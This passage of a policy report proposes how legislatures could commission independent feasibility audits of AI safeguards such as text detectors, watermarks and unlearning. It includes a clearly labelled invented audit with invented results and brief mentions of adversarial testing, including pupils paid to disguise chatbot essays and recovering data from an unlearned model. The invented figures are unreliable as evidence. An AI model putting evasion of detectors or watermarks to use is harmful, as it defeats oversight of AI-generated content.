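The pilot was useful for comparing detectors but could not support a rule for schools. Its largest test set contained 1,503 AI summaries and only 180 human ones. Even a detector that made no mistakes on those 180 could have a false positive rate of about 1.7%. Those summaries were also not fully independent, since four people wrote about each of 45 topics. One measure was the detection rate when a detector wrongly flags 10% of human texts, which is far too many to justify accusations based on its results.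 The study also excluded text that people and AI wrote together.

NIST (2026) tightened the rules for its 2026 text challenge. Teams must finish training their detectors before submitting them, and NIST runs the software on its own servers with material the teams never see. NIST may keep that material secret afterwards. Teams may not advertise their ranking or suggest that NIST endorses their product. In autumn 2026, NIST listed this challenge and another on image watermarks as under way, but had not yet posted the evaluation plan for the watermark challenge. NIST is also planning a draft standard for measuring whether watermarks and signed metadata work.

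These programmes are voluntary, so the weakest products may never be submitted. They also measure general performance, while an audit concerns one proposed use. NIST's draft guide to building custom assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what a legislature needs because it starts from an organisation's own objectives.

### An invented audit of a school detector

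This example is invented, including the product and all the results. A bill would ban chatbot-written homework essays in secondary schools but let pupils use AI to correct their grammar. It would require schools to check essays with a detector whose vendor calls it "99% accurate". Each year, schools set a million essays of at least 300 words, and the auditors assume that chatbots write 10% of them.

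The auditors first rewrite the claim: "In 2027, version 4 of the detector, at its standard threshold, flags at least 80% of chatbot-written essays of 300 words or more. It flags fewer than 0.1% of essays that pupils aged 14 to 18 wrote themselves, with or without AI grammar correction. These rates hold for a million essays a year, at ten cents each, even when pupils spend up to an hour disguising the text." The 0.1% limit comes from the legislature, which will accept no more than 900 wrongful flags among the 900,000 essays that pupils write themselves.

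The auditors then ask 12,000 pupils to write one essay each under supervision, and they collect chatbot essays on the same topics. They also offer pupils a prize for getting chatbot essays past the detector.

| Test | Essays flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' own essays | 4 of 12,000 | Upper bound of 0.08%, within the limit |
| Of these, by pupils still learning English | 3 of 1,500 | Upper bound of 0.5%, so not shown to be within the limit |
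| Pupils' essays after AI grammar correction | 380 of 1,000 | 38%, far above the limit |
| Chatbot essays, not disguised | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95%, above the minimum |
| Chatbot essays that pupils disguised for up to an hour | 600 of 1,000 | 60%, below the minimum |

The vendor's slogan is true of the 12,000 pupils' essays and 2,000 undisguised chatbot essays taken together, on which the detector was right 99.3% of the time. But if pupils used AI to correct 30% of the essays they wrote, the detector would wrongly flag about 103,000 essays a year. That is more than the 95,000 chatbot essays it would catch even if nobody disguised any.

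The audit also raises the estimated cost. The software would cost $100,000 a year, but if teachers spent half an hour on each of roughly 198,000 flags, at $40 an hour, their time would cost almost $4 million. The detector would not cover another 250,000 essays a year that are shorter than 300 words.

The auditors give a separate verdict for each use:

- **Supported:** flagging undisguised chatbot essays at schools that ban all AI help, as a reason to talk to the pupil.
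- **Not shown:** the same use for pupils who are still learning English. A larger test might settle it.
- **Refuted:** use at schools that allow AI grammar correction, and reliable detection of disguised essays.
- **Not tested:** essays under 300 words.

The verdict expires at the end of 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the detector or the detector catches fewer than 80% of essays from a newly released chatbot. The bill as written fails the audit because it would require all schools to use the detector while permitting the kind of help that triggers most of its false flags.

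### Auditing a claim of impossibility

The sampling rules above don't work for a claim that nobody can build something. If ten teams have failed, it doesn't follow that the next has less than a 30% chance of success, because inventors don't choose their methods at random and they learn from earlier failures. An audit of a "cannot" claim therefore needs three other kinds of evidence.

The easiest check is to look for an existing example that would refute the claim, starting with the people most likely to know of one. PCAST did this after finding that several forensic methods lacked proper validation. It invited the methods' defenders to send any suitable studies it had missed, and 26 parties replied. The Justice Department, which had a strong reason to find such studies, concluded that it had none to add (PCAST's addendum describes the exchange). For AI safeguards, auditors should also ask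 companies what they have built privately, and the companies should be under a duty to answer truthfully.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence when it covers more of the field. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city, where hearing from 99% of residents that they had no burglary is much better evidence that none occurred than hearing it from only 10%. Auditors can compile a nearly complete list of products on sale, but not of techniques that someone might invent.

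If the claim rests on a theorem, auditors check whether the proof is correct, whether its assumptions hold in practice, and whether its conclusion covers the duty in the bill. For Zhang and colleagues' watermark theorem, auditors could test the two assumptions about the attacker on the content the bill covers. If the bill only requires a mark to survive ordinary edits, the theorem's conclusion doesn't cover that duty, and the other checks are unnecessary.

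If neither an example nor a proof settles whether a task is feasible, someone has to attempt it. A sponsor could pay several teams to try different methods, with enough time and money for a serious effort, and require them to publish the reasons for any failure. If they all fail for the same reason, that may point to a real barrier. If nobody will fund an attempt, the audit should report the task as untested.

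A good finding of infeasibility is limited to a specific policy and the technology available at a stated time. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested whether detectors could enforce a rule that lets scientists use AI to polish their peer reviews but not to write them. The detectors misclassified too many polished reviews as AI-generated. This conclusion covers only that policy and the detectors of the time. Better detectors might be able to enforce the rule later, and the same detectors might be able to enforce a complete ban.

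### Where audits run into trouble

Companies often keep their systems secret, sometimes for good reason. For example, anyone who can query a watermark detector without limit may learn how to remove or forge the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and having each company publish a hash of its settings, so that auditors can later confirm the settings haven't changed. But testing from outside can miss serious weaknesses, such as the hidden postcodes that Hu and colleagues recovered from an unlearned model. If a developer plans to release a model's weights, auditors need the same access the public will soon have. If a company refuses access, its claim should count as not shown.

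Illegal test material creates a different problem. Ofcom, for example, could not tell whether developers had tested their scanners honestly. A body with legal permission to hold abuse images could run the developers' software on them itself. NIST (2026) launched a programme with a similar arrangement in July 2026, called AI Technology Evaluation, in which data owners supply private test sets and NIST runs other people's models on them. NIST says the first three tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it has not yet tried the arrangement on anything as sensitive as abuse images. Outsiders still couldn't check whether the authorised body had labelled the images correctly, so a second authorised body should review a sample.

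Results can also go out of date before anyone publishes them. NIST launched its pilot in April 2024 and reported on it in June 2025, by which time newer models had replaced its reference generators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A team can shorten the delay by keeping its human-written test items and software ready and adding AI-written items whenever a major model appears. Results still need an expiry date, because vendors change their detectors too.

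Finally, developers may train their systems to do well on a test they can take repeatedly. NIST received 161 detector submissions in the pilot's third round, from seven teams including its own. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true false positive rate of 1%, to a test with 180 human texts. Each version has a 16% chance of making no mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one version looks perfect. Auditors can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and confirming the winner's result on new material.

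Secret test sets also help, but they conflict with PCAST's requirement that other scientists be able to examine the data. An audit team could meet both needs by publishing each test set after replacing it. Until then, critics would have to trust the team's labels or send someone to inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

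## How could a legislature commission an assessment and act on it?

A legislature could have an independent body test a feasibility claim before the final vote, and write the law so that the result determines whether a duty takes effect in full, takes effect in part or is delayed. Most parts of this arrangement have precedents. The US Congress once had a technology office that could subpoena documents, and some laws make a duty or a decision depend on an official finding. Combining these parts in one AI law is still a proposal.

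### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge the government's technical plans on the advice of the people who had proposed them. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own source of advice. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. These included its 1983 review of lie detectors.

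Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the OTA's board. They could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and government agencies had to supply information on request. But the law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it depended on tests run by others. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start an assessment. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, put the average length of an assessment at 18 months. The reports compared policy options without recommending one.

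Congress cut off the OTA's funding in 1995, and the agency closed on 29 September (Houghton, 1995, *In Memoriam*). Critics had called it slow and said it duplicated other agencies' work, but Graves and Schuman think the main reason was symbolic. Republicans had just won the House on a promise to cut waste, and they wanted to close one of Congress's own agencies before making deeper cuts elsewhere. The OTA was an easy target because it took less than 1% of Congress's budget and had few defenders outside the committees it served.

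Republican leaders also resented the OTA for questioning the feasibility of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the office of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a former congressman and physicist, later said it was clear to the OTA that the shield "wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so". Any office that judges feasibility will anger the people whose claims it rejects, and the OTA's board, split equally between the parties, did not protect it.

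### What replaced it

Congress first turned to the National Academies, private scientific bodies that had assessed car emissions in the 1970s and would later review lie detectors. It usually requested about 22 studies from them in each two-year Congress. Requests rose to 59 in 1997–98 but had returned to the usual level by 2001–02. The Congressional Research Service could not establish why they fell.

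The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, then took on part of the OTA's role. For its first technology assessment, Congress set aside up to $500,000 and asked for results by 15 June 2002. GAO published the report, which covered biometric border checks, in November 2002. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team, which had published 32 assessments by March 2025 and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 (GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025)). Brown's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists the agency's finished and current assessments since 2019. They include work on generative AI and forensic algorithms, but none has watermarks, AI-content detectors, message scanning or unlearning in its title.

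Congress never repealed the law that founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. On 29 October 2026, five representatives, led by Mark Takano, introduced a bill to create a successor, the Congressional Office of Technology (Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026)). *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill specifies no funding and that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. That is long enough to summarise existing research but not to run new tests.

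A new office would also need legislators to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) predicts that members will bring their questions early if the office does its job well. The brief rise in requests to the National Academies suggests that making experts available is not enough.

### Which body should do the work?

The table gives a rough judgement of the main candidates.

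| Body | Speed | Cost | Legal power over companies | Technical access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary offices (POST, STOA) | Fast for briefings | Low | Little | Weak | Good |
| GAO | Mixed | Moderate | Weak | Good for government, weak for companies | Good |
| National academies | Slow | High | None | Depends on cooperation | Good |
| Standards institutes | Fast once a test exists | Moderate | Usually none | Good for systems that companies submit | Mostly good |
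| AI security institutes | Fast | High | Usually little | Good where developers agree | Mixed |
| Regulators | Mixed | Moderate | Often strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Contracted experts | Fast | Varies | None | Depends on vendors | Varies |

POST, the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, mainly supports the committees of both Houses, according to the House of Commons Library's *Open Day* (2025). Outside experts review all its reports, and a board scrutinises them before publication (POST). EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an older comparison by a network of such offices, lists six specialists at POST and direct costs of about £500,000 a year. Those costs are less than half the lowest estimate for setting up Ofcom's accreditation scheme with independent testing. POST can therefore tell members what the evidence shows, but it could hardly run a large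 trial itself.

STOA, the European Parliament's technology panel, works through studies, workshops and conferences. In 2024 it covered subjects from textiles to mental privacy, according to ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025). Covering such a wide range helps a parliament notice a problem early, but testing one technique thoroughly takes a more specialised team.

GAO is larger, and Congress can give a study priority by requiring it in law. But GAO's legal right to "agency records" (U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*) doesn't help when the evidence is on a private company's servers. When GAO studied generative AI, the commercial developers it met did not disclose details about their training data.

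The National Academies have the strongest reputation for expertise but are slow. In 2006 one of their executives, Peter Blair, told Congress that a study took 18 months on average, after six to nine months to arrange a contract. At that pace, a study ordered on the first day of a two-year Congress would finish, at the earliest, on the day that Congress ends and its unpassed bills lapse. A standing contract could remove most of the initial wait.

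Standards institutes and AI security institutes are better equipped to run tests. NIST already runs software submitted by companies on secret test material. Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists who test advanced models, but much of its access depends on agreements with the developers. An institute that needs a company's goodwill for future tests may hesitate to publish a harsh verdict.

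Regulators often have the legal power the institutes lack, but they may have to judge a policy they are responsible for, as California's Department of Justice did with microstamping. Contractors can start quickly but may depend on the industry for other work, like the company that ran Australia's age-check trial.

A sensible arrangement would have a parliamentary office or a national academy write the question and sign the verdict, while a testing institute runs the experiments. The legislature would lend both its power to demand evidence. The regulator would give evidence like any other witness but would have no vote on the verdict. This division of work is a proposal, but it has some precedent in the OTA and the National Academies, which both relied heavily on outside experts.

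### The terms of a commission

The second column of this table describes what particular bodies have done. The third is a proposal.

| Term | Existing practice | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Question | GAO discusses a study's scope with Congress first | One complete feasibility claim, with error limits that legislators have set |
| Access | The OTA's board could subpoena documents | Companies must supply working systems, data and earlier test results |
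| Conflicts of interest | The OTA's director and deputy could hold no other job | Nobody with a current financial stake may sign the verdict, and all signatories publish their past ties |
| Publication | The OTA could publish its work, with exceptions such as national security | Everyone gets the report on the same day, without details that would help attackers |
| Dissent | POST's board scrutinises reports before publication | A board may comment but not change findings, and the report prints signed dissents |
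| Budget | Congress capped the cost of GAO's first assessment | Public money covers the whole study and one repeat |
| Deadline | Congress set a date, which GAO missed by five months | The verdict is due 60 days before the final vote |

The question put to the assessors needs the most care, because both sides can claim that the answer to a vague question supports them. "Are age checks feasible?" invites the answer that they "can be done". A better question would be whether a named type of check wrongly admits fewer than 5% of 15-year-olds and wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of 16-year-olds. Legislators choose those limits, and the assessors report whether the technique meets them. *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, an article by GAO's team in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a discussion of scope as the first stage of the team's work. That discussion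 would be the time to agree on the limits.

The assessors should also compare several designs instead of endorsing one bill. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the policy options, from honest brokers, who use it to widen them. The OTA worked as an honest broker. An assessor that recommended a bill would have a reason to defend that bill when later tests went badly.

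The commission should let assessors test working AI systems under a duty of confidentiality, because the power to obtain documents is not enough. Assessors may need to query a system thousands of times, or examine a model's weights for information that was supposed to be removed. A company could have 14 days to check the draft assessment for factual errors and trade secrets, but it could not veto a finding.

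The new American bill shows how conflicts of interest can arise. According to Will, the office could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. They bring current knowledge that civil servants may lack. But an engineer who will soon return to a detector company should not sign an assessment of detectors, even if that company's product is not in the test.

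Funding should be available before the work begins and should not depend on the result. The National Research Council's review of lie detectors cost $860,000 and mostly examined existing studies. A study that recruits thousands of people or hires attackers could cost several times as much. If companies have to contribute, a levy on the whole industry is safer than letting each vendor hire and pay its own assessor.

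The legislature also needs a rule for late assessments. If legislators had to wait indefinitely, opponents of a bill could defeat it by delaying the assessment. A fair rule would let the vote go ahead, but only on a version of the duty that would take effect only if the assessment later found it feasible.

### Four ways to make a verdict count

The choice of legal clause should depend on which mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the technique will work. Let *F* be the harm if the duty starts and the technique fails, and *W* the harm if the law waits although the technique would have worked. Starting the duty has the lower expected harm when:

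(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *W*)

If a failed duty would do nine times as much harm as a needless wait, legislators should hold back until they are more than 90% confident that the duty can be met. If waiting would do three times as much harm as a failure, they need only 25% confidence. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a rough ratio is enough to show who should have to prove their case. Judge Leventhal reasoned in a similar way about car emissions when he asked whether wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one.

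| Clause | Who bears the burden of proof | If the assessor wrongly finds that it works | If the assessor wrongly finds that it doesn't | When review happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright duty | Supporters, before the vote | The duty fails or harms people until the law changes | Legislators probably drop the duty | Only if the law sets a date |
| Feasibility qualifier | Usually the company, in a dispute | The regulator may demand too much | Companies may do too little | Case by case |
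| Trigger clause | Supporters, before the duty starts | The duty starts too early | The duty stays off | Possibly never, unless the law sets dates |
| Technology-forcing standard with a waiver | Companies, before the deadline | Companies need a waiver | Companies get a waiver they don't need | Before the deadline and when a waiver ends |

An outright duty to use a technique makes sense when the technique has already passed a demanding test under the conditions in the bill. Companies then know exactly what to do. But the duty stays in force even if attackers later defeat the technique, so the law should set a date for a new assessment.

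A feasibility qualifier adapts more easily, but it can leave each company to judge its own limits, as the EU's code of practice largely does. To narrow that freedom, the law could presume that whatever the independent assessor finds feasible is feasible for every company, unless a company proves that its case differs. A small developer could show that it lacks the necessary equipment, but it could not simply choose an easier test.

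Trigger clauses exist in several fields. A 2025 American law requires the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to certify that experimental projects are budget-neutral before officials approve them. Brown cites this as a rule that GAO's work contributed to. California's microstamping law and section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act are closer to the AI cases, and they show two problems that can arise. The certificate may cover patents or paperwork instead of performance, and companies that dislike the duty may decline to submit anything for certification.

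A technology-forcing standard avoids the second problem because a company gains nothing by holding back. Congress used one for car emissions but later postponed the limits, so the method has been tried but is still vulnerable to lobbying. It suits cases where waiting is harmful and a failed attempt does little damage. A trigger clause is safer for scanning private messages, where a failed attempt could expose innocent people.

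### A model clause

This proposed clause concerns watermarks in AI-generated images and assumes that the assessor has published a first verdict before the final vote.

1. A company that runs an AI image generator for the public must watermark every image it generates. The watermark must meet the standards in the Schedule.
2. Section 1 applies from 1 January 2028 if the Assessor's latest verdict is "works". If the verdict is "works under conditions", section 1 applies only under those conditions. If the verdict is "does not work yet", section 1 does not apply.
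3. The Assessor must issue a new verdict within 12 months of "does not work yet" and within 24 months of any other verdict. If anyone submits a watermark that appears to meet the standards, the Assessor must issue a new verdict within 90 days. A change of verdict takes effect after six months.
4. If a verdict is more than six months overdue, section 1 applies in full until the Assessor issues one.
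5. The regulator must exempt a company for up to 12 months if independent tests show that it cannot comply.
6. Companies must give the Assessor the systems and data it needs.

Suppose the Schedule requires a detector to find at least 95% of marked images after each listed edit, and to wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked images. The following results are invented.

**The detector works.** It finds 97% of marked images after the most damaging edit and flags none of 50,000 unmarked images. By the rule of three, its false positive rate is probably below 0.006%. It meets both standards, so the duty starts on 1 January 2028. If the assessor was wrong, companies that can't comply may seek an exemption under section 5, but must support their request with independent tests.

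The detector **works under conditions**. It finds 97% of marked photographs and paintings but only 80% of simple line drawings, which have little texture to hide a mark in. The duty therefore excludes line drawings. The assessor has to define them in a way software can check, or a company could call any difficult picture a line drawing.

The verdict is **"does not work yet"** because the detector finds only 70% of marked images after a screenshot. Nobody has to add a watermark, but companies must still supply evidence. If the verdict is wrong, it delays the duty to add a watermark by at most 18 months if the assessor is on time, because the next verdict is due within 12 months and takes effect six months later. A rival or a university could shorten the delay by submitting a better watermark.

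Section 4 removes the incentive to obstruct the assessor, because the duty eventually takes effect even without a verdict. That default is reasonable for image watermarks, where a failed mark does limited harm. A law on message scanning should instead delay the duty until the assessor gives a favourable verdict. Certificates, waivers and automatic start dates all have precedents, but the rule for overdue verdicts and the 90-day challenge would need a trial run.

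### Would assessments become a tool of delay?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that industries have often demanded more evidence to postpone regulation. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted doubtful science and then cited the resulting disagreement as a reason not to act. They add that the evidence depends on regulation, because companies disclose little about their systems unless they are forced to.

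Their argument mainly concerns evidence that AI causes harm, whereas a feasibility assessment asks whether a remedy works. But companies could exploit either kind of study to delay regulation. Delay can also happen without bad faith, as the long wait for an American rule on drunk-driving technology shows. A fixed deadline, and a default outcome if the assessment misses it, would limit the damage.

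Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence. A legislature could immediately require companies to keep test results and give assessors access, while assessors are still determining whether a disputed duty is feasible. These requirements wouldn't directly protect anyone in the meantime, so if people are likely to die during the wait, legislators should prefer a technology-forcing standard.

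### Could companies or politicians capture the assessors?

Independent experts are hard to find. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of the computer science academics studied had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Banning everyone with past ties would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Disclosure is therefore essential, but it is often incomplete. Casper and colleagues report that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. According to a later note, some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not identify them.

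Companies can also influence assessors without paying them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex information. Assessors who run their own tests depend less on those submissions. They should also hire both people who expect the technique to work and people who expect it to fail, and let each group propose tests.

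Political pressure is harder to prevent. Guaranteeing the OTA's funding for several years would have made it harder for Congress to punish the office for an unwelcome report, but a determined majority can always repeal a guarantee. Publishing the test data offers some protection, because other scientists could repeat the analysis after an office closes.

### Do findings go out of date too quickly?

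An assessment that takes 18 months may describe products that are no longer sold. GAO said it could not make definitive statements about the risks of generative AI because the technology was evolving rapidly and developers keep key technical information private.

A legislature can reduce this problem by writing the required performance into the law and leaving the choice of product open. Assessors can then repeat the same test on new products, which is faster than designing another study. Repeat tests cost money, so they should be most frequent for techniques that attackers are trying to defeat.

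An outdated negative verdict is easier to overlook than an outdated positive one. Companies and wrongly accused people will complain if a duty no longer works, but when a duty is suspended because of old results, the companies it would cover have little reason to mention that the technique has improved. The model clause therefore requires more frequent reviews after a verdict of "does not work yet" and lets outsiders force a review.

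### Should laws ever aim beyond present technology?

Some laws should set requirements that existing technology cannot yet meet, and a badly designed assessment could discourage them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes a test of whether a policy's technical requirements are feasible "with current or near-future technology". A strict reader applying this test could have marked down the 1970 exhaust limits, although the catalytic converters that eventually met them went into mass production within five years.

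A legislature can set an ambitious technical requirement without taking for granted that it can be met. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys policies that would control AI through its chips and finds that they assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. A technology-forcing law should instead state that the technique is not ready and explain why legislators expect it to be ready by the deadline.

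For such a law, the assessor should forecast the chance of success by the deadline, identify the problems engineers still have to solve, and set milestones that would show whether they are on course. If the deadline is five years away, one milestone might be for a working prototype to pass an independent test by the end of the second year. If none passes, legislators could extend the deadline, fund more research or drop the duty before companies build factories to meet it.
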